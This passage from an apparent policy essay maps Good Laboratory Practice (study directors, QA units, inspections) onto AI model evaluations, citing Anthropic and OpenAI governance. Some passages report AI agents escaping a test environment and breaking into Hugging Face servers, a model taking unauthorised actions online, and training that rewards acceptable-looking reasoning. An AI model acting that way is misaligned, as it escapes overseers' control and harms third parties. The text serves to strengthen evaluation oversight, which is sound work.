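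A written plan would have given staff a specific condition to test before the first run, for instance by trying to open a public website from the model's computer, though it would not have prevented the misconfiguration. Good records would also have made it easier to answer questions afterwards. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully explained which models, evaluation types and period the 141,006 runs covered.

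Internet access isn't always a deviation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these incidents with one in AISI's testing, in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. The access was part of AISI's design, so the question there is whether the design was safe. Some runs did have setup errors, which may have made the task harder, according to SecurityBrief UK.

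### Lapses that Anthropic reported itself

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company disclosed that its first review of its own compliance had found several lapses. A fuller account by Anthropic (2026), on the page where it logs changes to the policy, lists four:

- Staff finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
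- They replaced the tests of autonomy named in the policy without updating the policy.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- The evaluations in one area were not designed to establish a safety margin that the policy called for, meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

The late evaluations resemble a GLP deviation. Anthropic recorded the delay, explained that staff had used the time to improve elicitation, and judged the effect minimal. Replacing the autonomy tests was a deliberate change, so a laboratory would have needed an amendment. Anthropic may well be right that the new tests were better, but a laboratory would still have to document the change. Anthropic says its policy had been unclear about how and where staff should note such changes.

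The weak elicitation is the most serious of the four because it could have hidden a dangerous ability. Anthropic considered substantial underestimation unlikely and said the models were far enough from its thresholds, but it was judging the effect of shortcomings in its own tests. A written elicitation budget would have exposed the gap when the tests ran, instead of in a review at the end of the policy's first year.

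Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. GLP would allow this. Managers can change an SOP if they authorise significant changes in writing, and the laboratory must keep a dated file of the old versions. Anthropic's public log serves a similar purpose. As of 2 December 2026, it listed version 3.4 as current and linked to marked-up comparisons for recent versions (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had issued five versions that year.

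A signed and dated change can still be self-serving. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because nobody would write strict rules that could never be loosened. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a model is about to trigger the rule. GLP's amendment requirements would show when a rule was changed and the stated reason, but others would have to judge whether that reason was good enough.

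The Risk Report also disclosed newer lapses. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's admission that some training runs had accidentally let a model's written reasoning influence its reward. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which weakens later safety tests that rely on reading that reasoning. The estimated share of affected training episodes ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it had believed the problem was almost entirely fixed before it found further sources.

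In another case, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off for about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors, over almost a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic assessed the effect by screening all the contractors' messages with an AI model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The safeguards failed in daily use, not in an evaluation, but the case shows how much work a serious assessment of a deviation can take.

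### Exploratory testing

Under a fixed plan, a researcher who needs a signature to change a prompt may stop trying new ones and miss a dangerous ability that would have appeared only on the fiftieth attempt. Anthropic's experience with its three-month deadline suggests that a rigid rule can make tests worse.

The GLP rules exclude "basic exploratory studies" of whether a product has any potential use, or of its physical and chemical characteristics (section 58.3(d) of the Code of Federal Regulations). Whether the rules cover a study depends on its purpose rather than its size or novelty. In 1987 a commenter asked about the routine safety tests that makers of biological products run on each batch before using it in clinical trials. The FDA replied that the rules already covered these tests because they were meant to establish safety and to support an application to sell the product. By the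 same reasoning, even a quick repeat of an old test on a new model checkpoint would need a study plan if managers intended to rely on it for a release decision.

The line between informal testing and a formal study is harder to draw in AI. A laboratory is unlikely to run a 90-day rat study informally, see the results and then write a plan for the formal study. A researcher can do this with an AI test in an afternoon, using the same model, questions and software. The team would then follow a genuine plan exactly, but its author would have already known the score when writing it.

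Elicitation is also hard to plan in advance, because finding the best prompts takes exploration. The invented plan therefore allows two weeks of practice on a different network and then freezes the prompts. This works only if the practice network is similar enough for the prompts to work on the test network too. If the model does something alarming during practice, the company can't ignore it just because the official test hasn't started.

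The FDA's position is that even a badly run study can reveal a hazard. By the same reasoning, developers should act on a danger they find during exploration, whether or not they had a plan. They should not cite exploratory runs that found nothing as evidence that a model is safe. To support that claim, they would need a planned test and a count of all earlier runs of the same model on the same tasks.

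Preregistration would make the planned test more convincing. Researchers in medicine and psychology preregister a study by filing a dated plan with a public registry before they collect data. GLP doesn't require this, and the laboratory keeps the plan in its own files. An AI developer may be unable to publish its plan without revealing hazardous details or test questions, but it could publish a digital fingerprint of the plan. An auditor who later received the plan could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed it.

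The fingerprint would not prove that the team wrote the plan before seeing any results. A developer could also register five plans and reveal only the one that produced good results. To detect that, an auditor would need a list of every plan the developer registered and the logs of every run on the model.

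## The study director as the one person responsible

Somebody has to approve a study plan, sign its amendments and judge whether a deviation matters. Under GLP this is the study director, whom section 58.33 of the Code of Federal Regulations describes as the "single point of study control". The director needs suitable education, training or experience, and must make sure that:

- staff follow the approved protocol and any approved changes to it
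- they record and verify all data accurately, including unexpected reactions in the animals
- they note unforeseen problems when these occur, correct them and document the correction
- the animals match the description in the protocol
- everyone follows the GLP rules
- the raw data, protocol, specimens and final report reach the archive by the end of the study.

The director doesn't have to do all this personally. In 1984 the FDA proposed deleting the words "and verified" from the rule on data, because laboratory managers thought the words obliged the director to witness every measurement. The FDA kept them in its 1987 revision but explained that the person who collects the data and that person's supervisor normally do the checking. The director of the sweetener study doesn't have to watch the rats being weighed, but must make sure that somebody checks the weights.

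Two commenters wanted managers to take over the archiving, arguing that managers have immediate control of the records. The FDA refused because it regarded the archived records as the lasting proof that a study was valid. It thought the study director, as the person in control of the study, should make sure they were complete.

### Why GLP insists on one person

Manufacturers and laboratories submitted most of the 33 comments on the 1987 revision. Several commenters objected to section 58.33 as a whole, arguing that it implied the director must be technically competent in every part of a study. A rat study can involve chemistry, blood analysis, pathology and statistics, and hardly anyone is expert in all four. One commenter wanted the director only to "coordinate" the work.

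The FDA replied that it did not expect directors to be competent in everything, but that they had to take responsibility for the whole study, including the parts that other specialists carried out. If the director only coordinated, the laboratory would have to employ someone else to be responsible. The agency's inspections had shown that without one responsible person, staff could receive conflicting instructions and carry out the protocol wrongly.

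The FDA gave no figures to support this. The OECD's *The Role and Responsibilities of the Study Director in GLP Studies* (1999) gives the same reason in almost the same words, so it is hardly separate evidence. But the problem is easy to see in the IBT case, where two managers supplied or ordered misleading figures for the Chemagro mouse studies. A dishonest study director could have done the same, but an inspector would have known whose signature to ask about.

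OECD guidance allows only one study director at a time. Directors can delegate technical tasks if they document the delegation, but they remain responsible for the result. If a director leaves, the replacement must work with QA staff to check whether the work so far complied with GLP. A director who returns from a holiday must find out whether anything went wrong in the meantime. The director should sign the final report only if satisfied that it is complete, true and accurate.

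### Studies at several sites

Suppose the sweetener laboratory sends its blood samples to a specialist laboratory abroad. The study director can't supervise the work there, so the managers of the second laboratory appoint a principal investigator, who acts for the director in that phase of the study. The OECD originally devised this role for field studies, such as crop trials in several regions.

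In its guidance on multi-site studies, the OECD (2002) calls for a single study plan, a single study director and a single final report. The principal investigator agrees in writing to follow the plan, for instance by signing it. If a blood sample thaws in transit, the principal investigator documents the deviation and reports it to the director, who must acknowledge it. The principal investigator also gives written assurance that the work complied with GLP.

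The director may rely partly on these assurances, but the director's signature on the final report covers every site. Only the director can amend the plan or the final report. The guidance also advises directors to deal with principal investigators directly instead of through intermediaries, and to test telephone numbers and email addresses in advance.

Under the guidance, a "site" can be another department of the same organisation, so an AI developer's infrastructure team could count as one. The guidance also gives the study director control of the sponsor's staff for any part of a study that the sponsor carries out. An outside evaluator who directed a test could therefore give instructions to the developer's engineers. That would be a large concession for a developer, but without it the evaluator would be signing for work that someone else controlled.

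### Who answers for evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI

A study director is responsible for the test and interprets its results, but does not decide whether the product goes on sale. The table compares this arrangement with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| | GLP study | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an individual test? | The study director | The policy assigns nobody | The framework assigns nobody |
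| Who interprets the results? | The study director | Internal experts draft the risk assessment; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether it is adequate | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides on release? | The sponsor, if the regulator permits it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |

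Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to being a named responsible person at either company. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. Under the current policy, the officer approves release decisions, interprets the policy, oversees how staff carry it out and receives reports of possible violations. The job is much more senior than a study director's. The officer answers for the company's compliance with a policy, and could do so conscientiously without knowing why somebody restarted a particular run.

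The weak elicitation that Anthropic found in its 2024 compliance review shows why it matters to have one person responsible. Anthropic reported that an internal document had already disclosed the weakness, but the public account attributes the judgment that the effect was probably small only to "we". In a GLP study, the director would have had to make that judgment and sign the report containing it.

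At OpenAI, staff collect the results of automated tests in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel that the company's leaders appoint. The Preparedness Framework does not specify who compiles the report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do next, but the leaders can act without the group. The board can reverse the leaders' decision.

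The framework dates from April 2025. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it rated Astra's cyber abilities as "Critical", the highest level.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements. The section on responsibility for managing risk assigns compliance with California's law to OpenAI OpCo LLC and with the EU's code of practice to OpenAI Ireland Limited. A regulator therefore knows which company to pursue, but still has to find the employee who can explain a particular test.

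OpenAI has also reorganised the work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) described a vacancy for a head of preparedness, who would lead the technical side of the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, but nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says its research leaders in these areas all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

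Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. That worry is reasonable for a release decision, which depends on all the subjects together. For individual tests, though, the division could be an improvement, because different studies can also have different directors under GLP. It would help if the person responsible for cybersecurity also signed for each cyber test, or named someone to do so.

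### A test with three teams and no director

Suppose three groups share the work for the 12 planned runs of the invented network test from the previous section, and nobody is in charge of the whole test. The developer's capability team writes the prompts and grades the results. An outside contractor builds and hosts the simulated network. The infrastructure team maintains the computers that run the model.

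After run 4, the infrastructure team is short of computers and starts stopping every job after eight hours, which doesn't give the model enough time to use its full token budget. After run 7, the contractor discovers that the network's login server has been rejecting some valid passwords, and fixes the server. The capability team finds that the model never obtained the secret file and reports "no successes in 12 runs".

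Each team has done its own job competently, and the reported number is correct. But in the first seven runs the faulty server could have locked out a model that had stolen a valid password, and the last five runs ended too early. None of the 12 runs followed the plan. Several questions have no obvious owner:

- Was the eight-hour limit a change to the plan, and who could have refused it?
- Should somebody have repeated the first seven runs after the repair?
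- Does a run that the computers cut short count as a failure or as an excluded run?
- Who vouches for "no successes in 12 runs" as a fair summary?

A study director would first have confirmed that managers had set aside enough computers, as OECD guidance requires. The contractor's project lead and an infrastructure engineer would have signed the plan as principal investigators. The engineer would then have known that a time limit needed the director's approval, and the contractor would have reported the login fault when it found it. The director could have stopped the test, repeated the affected runs or reported that the result was inconclusive.

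This works only if people tell the director what they are doing. An engineer who sets a limit for thousands of jobs may not know that one of them is a safety test. For this reason, the OECD wants staff at every site to learn during planning that their work is part of a study the director controls.

The Anthropic evaluations that accidentally reached the open internet also involved an outside partner. A study director would have had to settle, before the first run, whether Anthropic or the partner was checking the connection, though the director might also have missed the misconfiguration.

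### Drawbacks of relying on one person

A study director usually works for the laboratory, and sometimes for the company whose product is under test. Managers appoint directors and can replace them during a study. OECD guidance requires managers to document the replacement and the reasons for it, and under the American rules the change also appears in the protocol and the master schedule. A manager who removes an awkward director therefore leaves a record, although the recorded reason may not be the real one. Companies that pay for studies could also influence the conclusions, and the OECD has published a position paper on this possibility.

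AI developers have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would take over the role. This arrangement may give safety staff more say in how the company trains its models, but an evaluation lead under that executive would report bad news to someone who also wants the model finished. A developer could instead appoint a director from an outside testing organisation, but that person would know less about the model and how to elicit its abilities.

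Making one person responsible can also slow the work. If the same person must sign off on every changed prompt and failed run, researchers will either lose days waiting or stop asking. GLP reduces this risk by letting directors delegate, and the OECD advises managers to check a person's workload on the master schedule before assigning them another study. An AI developer could name a different director for each major evaluation and a deputy for tests that run overnight. Routine automated tests could share one director under a general plan.

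A company might also use the director as a scapegoat. By signing a GLP report, the director accepts responsibility for the validity of the data, while national law determines any legal liability. A junior researcher who signed for the network test but had no power over the infrastructure team would take the blame for other people's decisions. The director needs the authority to stop a run and to withhold the signature, and the company must not publish the result as a completed evaluation without that signature. Managers also have a duty under section 58.31 to make sure somebody corrects the problems QA staff report.

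The most difficult drawback is that the director both runs the study and interprets it. Someone who has spent three months on a test may be reluctant to conclude that it was too weak to show anything. But the director is also the person most likely to know that the login server was faulty, and an outsider interpreting the results could miss that. GLP keeps the two jobs together but adds a QA unit that is separate from the director and, in some studies, a second specialist who rereads the evidence.

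At OpenAI, an advisory group, not the testers, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so some of the interpretation is already separate from the testing. But the group can consider only the problems it hears about. If a named director signed the account of each major test in the Capabilities Report, the group would know whom to question. Each account would include any deviations from the test plan and the director's own view of what the test showed, and the group could disagree with that view.

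## The quality assurance unit: independence, duties and signed statement

More than 100 comments on the FDA's original proposal objected to a separate QA unit, according to the Federal Register of December 1978, and some warned that the cost would drive small laboratories out of business. The FDA kept the requirement but made it cheaper to meet by allowing the unit to be a single person, who can also have another job in the laboratory.

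### Seven duties

Section 58.35(b) of the Code of Federal Regulations gives the unit seven duties, roughly in the order in which a study meets them. In the 90-day sweetener study they would work like this:

1. When the study director signs the study plan, the unit adds the study to the master schedule.
2. It keeps a copy of the plan, so that it can check whether staff follow it.
3. It inspects the work. An inspector might watch a technician mix the doses, then sign a record of the date, the step, any problems and what staff did about them. If a problem could spoil the study, the unit tells the study director and management immediately.
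4. It sends them regular status reports, which also cover minor problems.
5. It checks that nobody departed from the plan or an SOP without authorisation and a written record.
6. It compares the final report with the raw data.
7. It signs the QA statement.

One commenter wanted the FDA to write "audit" instead of "inspect". The agency refused because an audit could mean only reading the records, and it wanted someone to watch the work in progress.

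In 1984 the FDA proposed dropping the status reports because routine reports of unremarkable findings did not seem essential. One commenter objected that managers who were half-hearted about GLP could then ignore problems. The FDA kept the reports in its 1987 revision because it concluded that managers needed them as evidence that the unit was working.

### The master schedule

The master schedule groups a laboratory's studies by the substance tested. Each entry gives the test system, the type of study, the starting date, the current status, the sponsor and the study director. The FDA says it requires the schedule so that managers can see whether they have enough staff and space. The schedule is also a defence against selective reporting, because if a company starts three studies of its sweetener and submits only the third, the other two are still listed.

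A laboratory can't list an abandoned study on the schedule by its dates alone. The FDA explained in its *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report, Aug 1979* (1979), published after a round of public briefings to answer laboratories' questions, that dates alone would not describe a study's status. It suggested entries such as "study terminated due to such-and-such". In 1987 the agency also refused to let laboratories index the schedule by study number alone. It again gave staffing and materials as the reason, but the decision also lets an inspector find every study of the sweetener in one place.

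The weak point is deciding which studies belong on the schedule. Studies that nobody intends to submit to the FDA need not appear, so a manager could label a study exploratory and not report it if the rats fell ill. The FDA partly addresses this in two ways. A company must still include its preliminary dose-finding studies in its application, even though they are exempt from GLP. Under *Part III*, the FDA's instructions for inspections, an inspector also copies the schedule and checks whether several of the studies marked "non-GLP" are labeled correctly. Neither measure would reliably uncover a study that the laboratory never recorded.

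An AI developer could index its schedule by model version. This invented extract includes the network test from the earlier evaluation plan.

| Model version | Evaluation | Plan signed | Status on 23 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 0914 | Taking over a company network | 1 October | Report signed on 22 October |
| Checkpoint 0914 | Biological uplift trial | 6 October | In progress; 31 of 60 volunteers have finished |
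| Checkpoint 0914 | Sabotage in coding tasks | 9 October | Stopped on 12 October because of a fault in the grading software |
| Checkpoint 0914 | Sabotage in coding tasks, new grader | 13 October | Report in draft |

The system card might mention only the second sabotage test. That could be proper, since a faulty grader produces worthless scores. But someone who had seen the schedule would know to ask what scores the first grader produced, and whether anyone noticed the fault before seeing them.

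### What independence means

The FDA defines independence study by study. The quality assurance unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and conduct the study it inspects. Even a study director may therefore serve as the QA unit for a colleague's study.

Some commenters on the 1987 revision wanted a permanently staffed unit, and others thought that nobody should monitor studies similar to their own. The FDA disagreed. It wanted inspectors to be able to act candidly, without bias or the appearance of a conflict of interest, and it thought that separating them from the staff of each study they inspected would achieve this at a cost small laboratories could afford. That seems optimistic, because the rule allowed two friends to inspect each other's studies and a junior scientist to inspect the boss's.

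The OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022) is stricter. It rules out "any hierarchical link, ascending or descending" between the inspector and the person inspected, so the junior scientist and the boss could not inspect each other. In a small laboratory, or one that seldom does GLP work, a scientist may act as an inspector, but only for studies in other departments that have no link to the scientist's own. The scientist must report on those studies directly to management.

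Both sets of rules allow a laboratory to bring in QA staff from outside. The FDA accepted consultants in 1978 but declined to require them, because it considered separation within the laboratory sufficient. The OECD wants a detailed written agreement with outside staff, and the final report must identify who they work for. Outsiders may find it easier to criticise the laboratory, but its managers still hire them.

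GLP does not make the unit independent of those managers. They appoint its staff, approve its procedures and decide how many inspectors it has. In its 1979 answers, the FDA required only that the unit report to someone with the authority to order corrections. The FDA allowed that person to be the manager in charge of drug safety evaluation, as long as the manager did not also direct the studies being inspected. By this standard, a QA unit at an AI developer could report to the head of safety. The rule prevents people from checking their own work, but it offers much less protection when everyone at a company hopes for the same result.

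### What the unit may not do

QA staff look for deviations but may not approve them. If they find that a technician took blood samples a day late, they tell the study director, who judges whether the delay matters. They also may not correct raw data, help carry out fixes to the study, or take over the study staff's quality control. These limits keep QA staff from having to inspect their own work, as an inspector who approved the late samples would later have to do.

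QA staff also may not judge the science. The FDA described the unit's function as "administrative rather than scientific" and did not require its members to be scientists. The OECD expects them to understand the basic concepts of the work and to ask a specialist when they need help. In the invented network test, a QA inspector could report that somebody had misconfigured the router, but not that the network was too simple to represent a real company's.

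The unit's main power is to withhold its signature. The OECD recommends that QA staff sign only if the evidence supports the study director's claim to have followed GLP. Any correction on which that claim depends must be made first. A regulator may reject a study with an incomplete QA statement, so even a fairly junior inspector has some leverage over a laboratory that is in a hurry.

A system card faces no such rejection, so an AI developer would have to create its own consequence for a missing signature. It could promise not to rely on a major evaluation in a release decision until the unit had signed. A weaker promise would be to mark every unsigned evaluation as unchecked. Without either promise, managers could treat the signature as a formality and leave it until after the launch.

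### Who may read the findings

FDA inspectors can examine a laboratory's rooms, specimens and raw data, but section 58.15(a) exempts the QA unit's findings, the actions it recommended and the actions staff took from routine inspections. The inspectors may see which study and phase the unit inspected, when, and who carried out the inspection. They may also ask managers to certify in writing that these inspections are taking place and that staff are following them up. In 1978 the FDA warned that anyone who submitted a false certificate could be prosecuted.

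The FDA gave up this access deliberately. Many commenters had argued that the unit's reports would lose their value to managers if the agency could read them, and the agency agreed that general access would weaken the system. A quality assurance inspector who expects a regulator to read the report has a reason to understate problems in writing and describe them fully only in conversation. In a later statement of the policy, the FDA (2007) reserved the right to obtain the reports in litigation or under a warrant.

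This limits the FDA less than it might seem to. If a technician mislabels a bottle, FDA inspectors can still look for the mistake by examining the bottle, the dosing records and the record of the deviation. They lose only the QA unit's account of it.

The FDA's arrangement can keep QA findings confidential because a regulator can check the underlying evidence. Most readers of a system card can't check it, so if an AI developer copied only the part convenient for it and kept every QA finding secret, those readers would have a signature and no way to verify it.

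The FDA recently dropped a similar bargain for medical devices. Since 2 February 2026, its inspectors have been able to read device makers' internal audits. In its *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), the FDA argues that this adds no burden because the companies already provide such documents to other regulators. The change does not apply to GLP laboratories. It may eventually show whether auditors write less frankly when a regulator can read their reports, but it is too early to tell. By 6 May the agency had done only just over 100 inspections under the new rule, according to RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (2026).

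For AI, a reasonable compromise would be to publish only some of the findings. The unit's notes and full inspection reports would stay inside the company, and only managers, the evaluation team and any outside assessor with access to the transcripts could read them. The published QA statement would list every finding still open when the unit signed and every finding that changed a reported result. Managers would then press the unit to close findings just before publication, and some inspectors would give in. But the outside assessor could compare the full reports with the published list, which would make closing findings under pressure riskier.

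### A QA unit at an AI developer

The unit should report to an executive who neither runs evaluations nor is responsible for the launch date, perhaps the chief risk officer. GLP would allow a closer connection, but a laboratory's study also goes to a regulator, while an AI developer usually makes the final decision about its own model. The executive would need the power to stop a run or hold back a report. The unit should also be able to take a dispute to the board without asking that executive first.

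A small developer could borrow inspectors from other teams, as the FDA permits. A researcher who studies persuasion could inspect the network test and would understand the logs better than a professional auditor. Financial conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts in the field own shares in leading AI companies, and someone whose savings depend on a successful launch has such a conflict even without working on the test. The GLP definition of independence doesn't cover this. A developer could at least require inspectors to declare such holdings and hire outsiders without them for its most important evaluations.

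The OECD expects QA staff to have direct, read-only access to a study's data, as well as to plans, SOPs, training records and the histories of changes in computer systems. The AI equivalents are transcripts, scores, settings, grading code and the record of who changed them. The unit would also need an automatic log of every job that ran the model, which has no equivalent in a toxicology laboratory. Researchers can start an AI test in minutes, so a schedule that relied on them to declare each one would soon have gaps. An inspector could use the log to look for runs on the test network that weren't part of a listed evaluation. Some transcripts would contain dangerous biological information, so a few inspectors would need clearance to read them.

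The unit might issue the following statement for the invented network test.

| Item | Entry in the QA statement |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Taking over a company network, checkpoint 0914; plan signed on 1 October |
| Inspections | 30 September: draft plan. 5 October: model version, settings and internet connection. 7 October: Amendment 1. 13 October: a run in progress and the record of the router fault. 16 October: grading. 20 October: final report |
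| Findings reported | To the evaluation lead and the chief risk officer, on the day of each inspection |
| Runs | The computer logs show 16 runs of this checkpoint on this network: 4 under the original budget and 12 under the amended one, of which 11 finished. The report accounts for all 16 |
| Changes and mistakes | One amendment and two deviations, all described in the report |
| Agreement with records | The report accurately reflects the transcripts, scores and logs |
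| Open findings | Nobody tested the router before the first run, although the SOP for new networks requires it |
| Signature | J. Okafor, quality assurance, 21 October. Took no part in the evaluation and has no reporting line to or from anyone who did |

The American rules require only the dates of the inspections and of the reports to management and the study director in the statement. In 1984 the FDA proposed adding the phases inspected and the number of inspections. It dropped the idea after receiving eleven objections, most of them about the extra reporting, and deciding that the information was already available under other provisions. The OECD requires the phases and a confirmation that the report reflects the raw data. The entries on runs and open findings go beyond both sets of requirements because readers of a system card have no other way to learn this information.

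The list of inspections also shows the reader what the unit missed. On 5 October the inspector checked the internet connection but not the router inside the network, and the team found the fault a week later. The statement lets a sceptical reader see which steps somebody independent did and didn't look at, but it doesn't guarantee that the test was sound.

### Proposals for internal audit

Most proposals for independent checking inside AI companies have come from corporate governance, where the usual model is internal audit. An internal audit team assesses whether a company's risk management works and reports directly to the board, which gives it more distance from managers than GLP requires. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argued for such teams and suggested that they could tell the board how well the company really managed its risks and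 give whistleblowers somewhere to go.

A more recent paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), discusses what internal audit could assess beyond tests of individual models and how much technical access the auditors would need. It also covers whether they should be employees or outsiders, given the need to protect secrets, and how often they could audit without slowing the company down. The paper argues that internal audit could help companies meet their duty to assess systemic risks under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It leaves to later research how to divide the work among internal auditors, external evaluators, safety teams and the board.

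GLP suggests an answer for part of that work. An internal auditor might check once a year whether the company has a sound process for testing models, but would probably never get to an individual run. A QA inspector would check whether run 7 of a particular test used the right checkpoint. The two could also support each other. The OECD expects management to verify that the QA programme works, and suggests that anyone who inspects it should be independent of the unit. A developer's internal auditors could do this inspection and give the results to the board.

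Brundage and colleagues regard an internal audit team on its own as too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance, even if it has some independence from product teams. They prefer outside auditors who don't rely heavily on one client for revenue and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. This seems right as a judgment about what the public should believe, and GLP is consistent with it, since government inspectors back up every QA unit. But outside auditors could not watch every run, and their work would go faster if somebody inside the company had already checked the records.

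### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what happens to employees who check a company's work and deal with outsiders. Chan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

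The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to a letter from the three, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

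The three were not a QA unit, and it is unclear from the published accounts who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't disclose without revealing the same sensitive information, or it may have punished people for being too frank with an outside investigator. People who weren't involved can't easily tell which happened, so a colleague deciding whether to report an awkward finding has to guess.

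QA inspectors at an AI developer would be in a similar position, handling some of the company's most sensitive records and sometimes having to discuss them with outsiders. GLP gives little guidance on protecting inspectors. Section 58.35 does not protect them from dismissal, and in 1978 the FDA withdrew a proposal that laboratories record their reasons for replacing a study director, because it accepted that the choice belonged to management.

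A developer that wanted people to believe its inspectors would have to go further. Before any investigation began, it could agree in writing which records inspectors may show to a named outside assessor without asking permission. Both sides could then refer to that agreement if the company later accused an inspector of sharing too much. Before dismissing an inspector, the company could also require an inquiry by someone outside the teams the inspector had checked, followed by board approval, and it could tell the outside assessor about any dismissal. It could still dismiss an inspector who leaked secrets, but not solely on the word of the managers whose work the inspector had criticised.

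## Inspecting studies, facilities and repeated processes

A small QA unit can't watch every technician all year, so it has to choose what to inspect and how often. The OECD recognises three types of inspection, covering the work on one study, a procedure that staff repeat in many studies, and the facilities and services that all the studies share.

| Type | What the inspector examines | Laboratory example | AI example |
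|---|---|---|---|
| Study-based | Work on one particular study | Mixing the doses for the 90-day sweetener study | Setting up and grading one cyber evaluation, such as the invented network test |
| Process-based | A routine procedure, whichever study it serves | Taking blood from rats, which technicians do in the same way for dozens of studies | A set of chemistry questions that staff run in the same way on every new model |
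| Facility-based | Buildings, equipment, computer systems, training and other shared services | The calibration of the balances and the condition of the archive | The computers that run the tests, and the controls on who can change the logs |

Who receives the results depends on the type of inspection. The unit reports the results of a study-based inspection to management and the director of that study. After a process-based inspection, it also informs every director whose study uses the procedure. It tells all study directors the results of a facility inspection, so that each can judge whether a problem affected their own work. Similarly, if an inspector at an AI developer found that a dozen engineers could delete test logs, every evaluation lead would need to know.

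In MHRA's *Risk based GLP quality assurance programme* (2015), a blog post from the UK's medicines regulator, an inspector recalled constant debate about where one type of inspection ends and the next begins, and about what counts as a critical phase. The UK GLP Monitoring Authority's *Guidance for GLP facilities*, issued the same year, states that a process-based inspection need not be specific to one type of study, correcting a common misconception. If staff prepare samples in much the same way for two types of study, one inspection can cover both. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that loads models with the same software for its cyber, biology and sabotage tests could inspect that step once for all three. If the cyber team used its own software, its loading step would need a separate inspection.

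### How often the rules require inspections

The FDA's 1978 rule required the QA unit to inspect each phase of a study periodically. If a study lasted more than six months, the unit had to inspect it every three months. In a shorter study, the unit had to inspect each phase at least once.

In its 1979 answers to laboratories, the FDA listed 12 phases of a typical feeding study. They run from approving the protocol to writing the report, and include checking that the test substance is evenly mixed into the feed, assigning the animals to cages and examining them after death. The agency wanted inspectors to inspect when they were most likely to find a problem before it could damage the data.

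The same answers were more lenient about studies of less than four weeks, allowing a laboratory to inspect phases at random as long as it designed the sampling statistically and covered every critical phase over a series of studies. The FDA did not let laboratories simply pick some representative operations, even when one argued that the same people carried out all its studies in much the same way.

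In April 1981 the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association petitioned the FDA for less frequent inspections of routine, repetitive phases. The FDA replied that November that the rule didn't need to change, because laboratories had probably been reading it too strictly. That was a generous interpretation, since the rule said "each phase". In 1984 the FDA proposed new wording to match its reply, citing the good results of its laboratory inspections.

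The revised rule of 1987 requires the unit to inspect each study at intervals "adequate to assure the integrity of the study". The EPA's parallel rule is almost identical. The FDA gave two reasons for the change. Its inspections had shown that toxicology testing was much better than it had believed in 1976. It also thought an inspector would learn more from one thorough examination of a phase, including its staff, equipment, procedures and raw data, than from a quick look at the same phase in study after study.

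Two commenters warned that laboratories trying to cut costs would comply less well without fixed intervals. The FDA answered that every study, "no matter how short", still needed at least one inspection while work was in progress, and that a laboratory should cover all phases across a series of studies. This minimum appears in the FDA's explanation of the rule, not in the rule itself. The commenters' worry was reasonable, because the good results came from laboratories working under the stricter wording or expecting it, and those results were not evidence of how careful the same laboratories would be with fewer inspections.

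Four other commenters went further and asked the FDA to drop the requirement to inspect each study, because inspecting many short ones took a lot of effort for little benefit. Two suggested that an inspection of one study could count for similar studies that the same staff did at about the same time. The FDA refused because the safety decision on a product can depend on any one of the studies submitted for it. It was convinced that only "vigorous inspection of each study" would find problems early enough to correct them.

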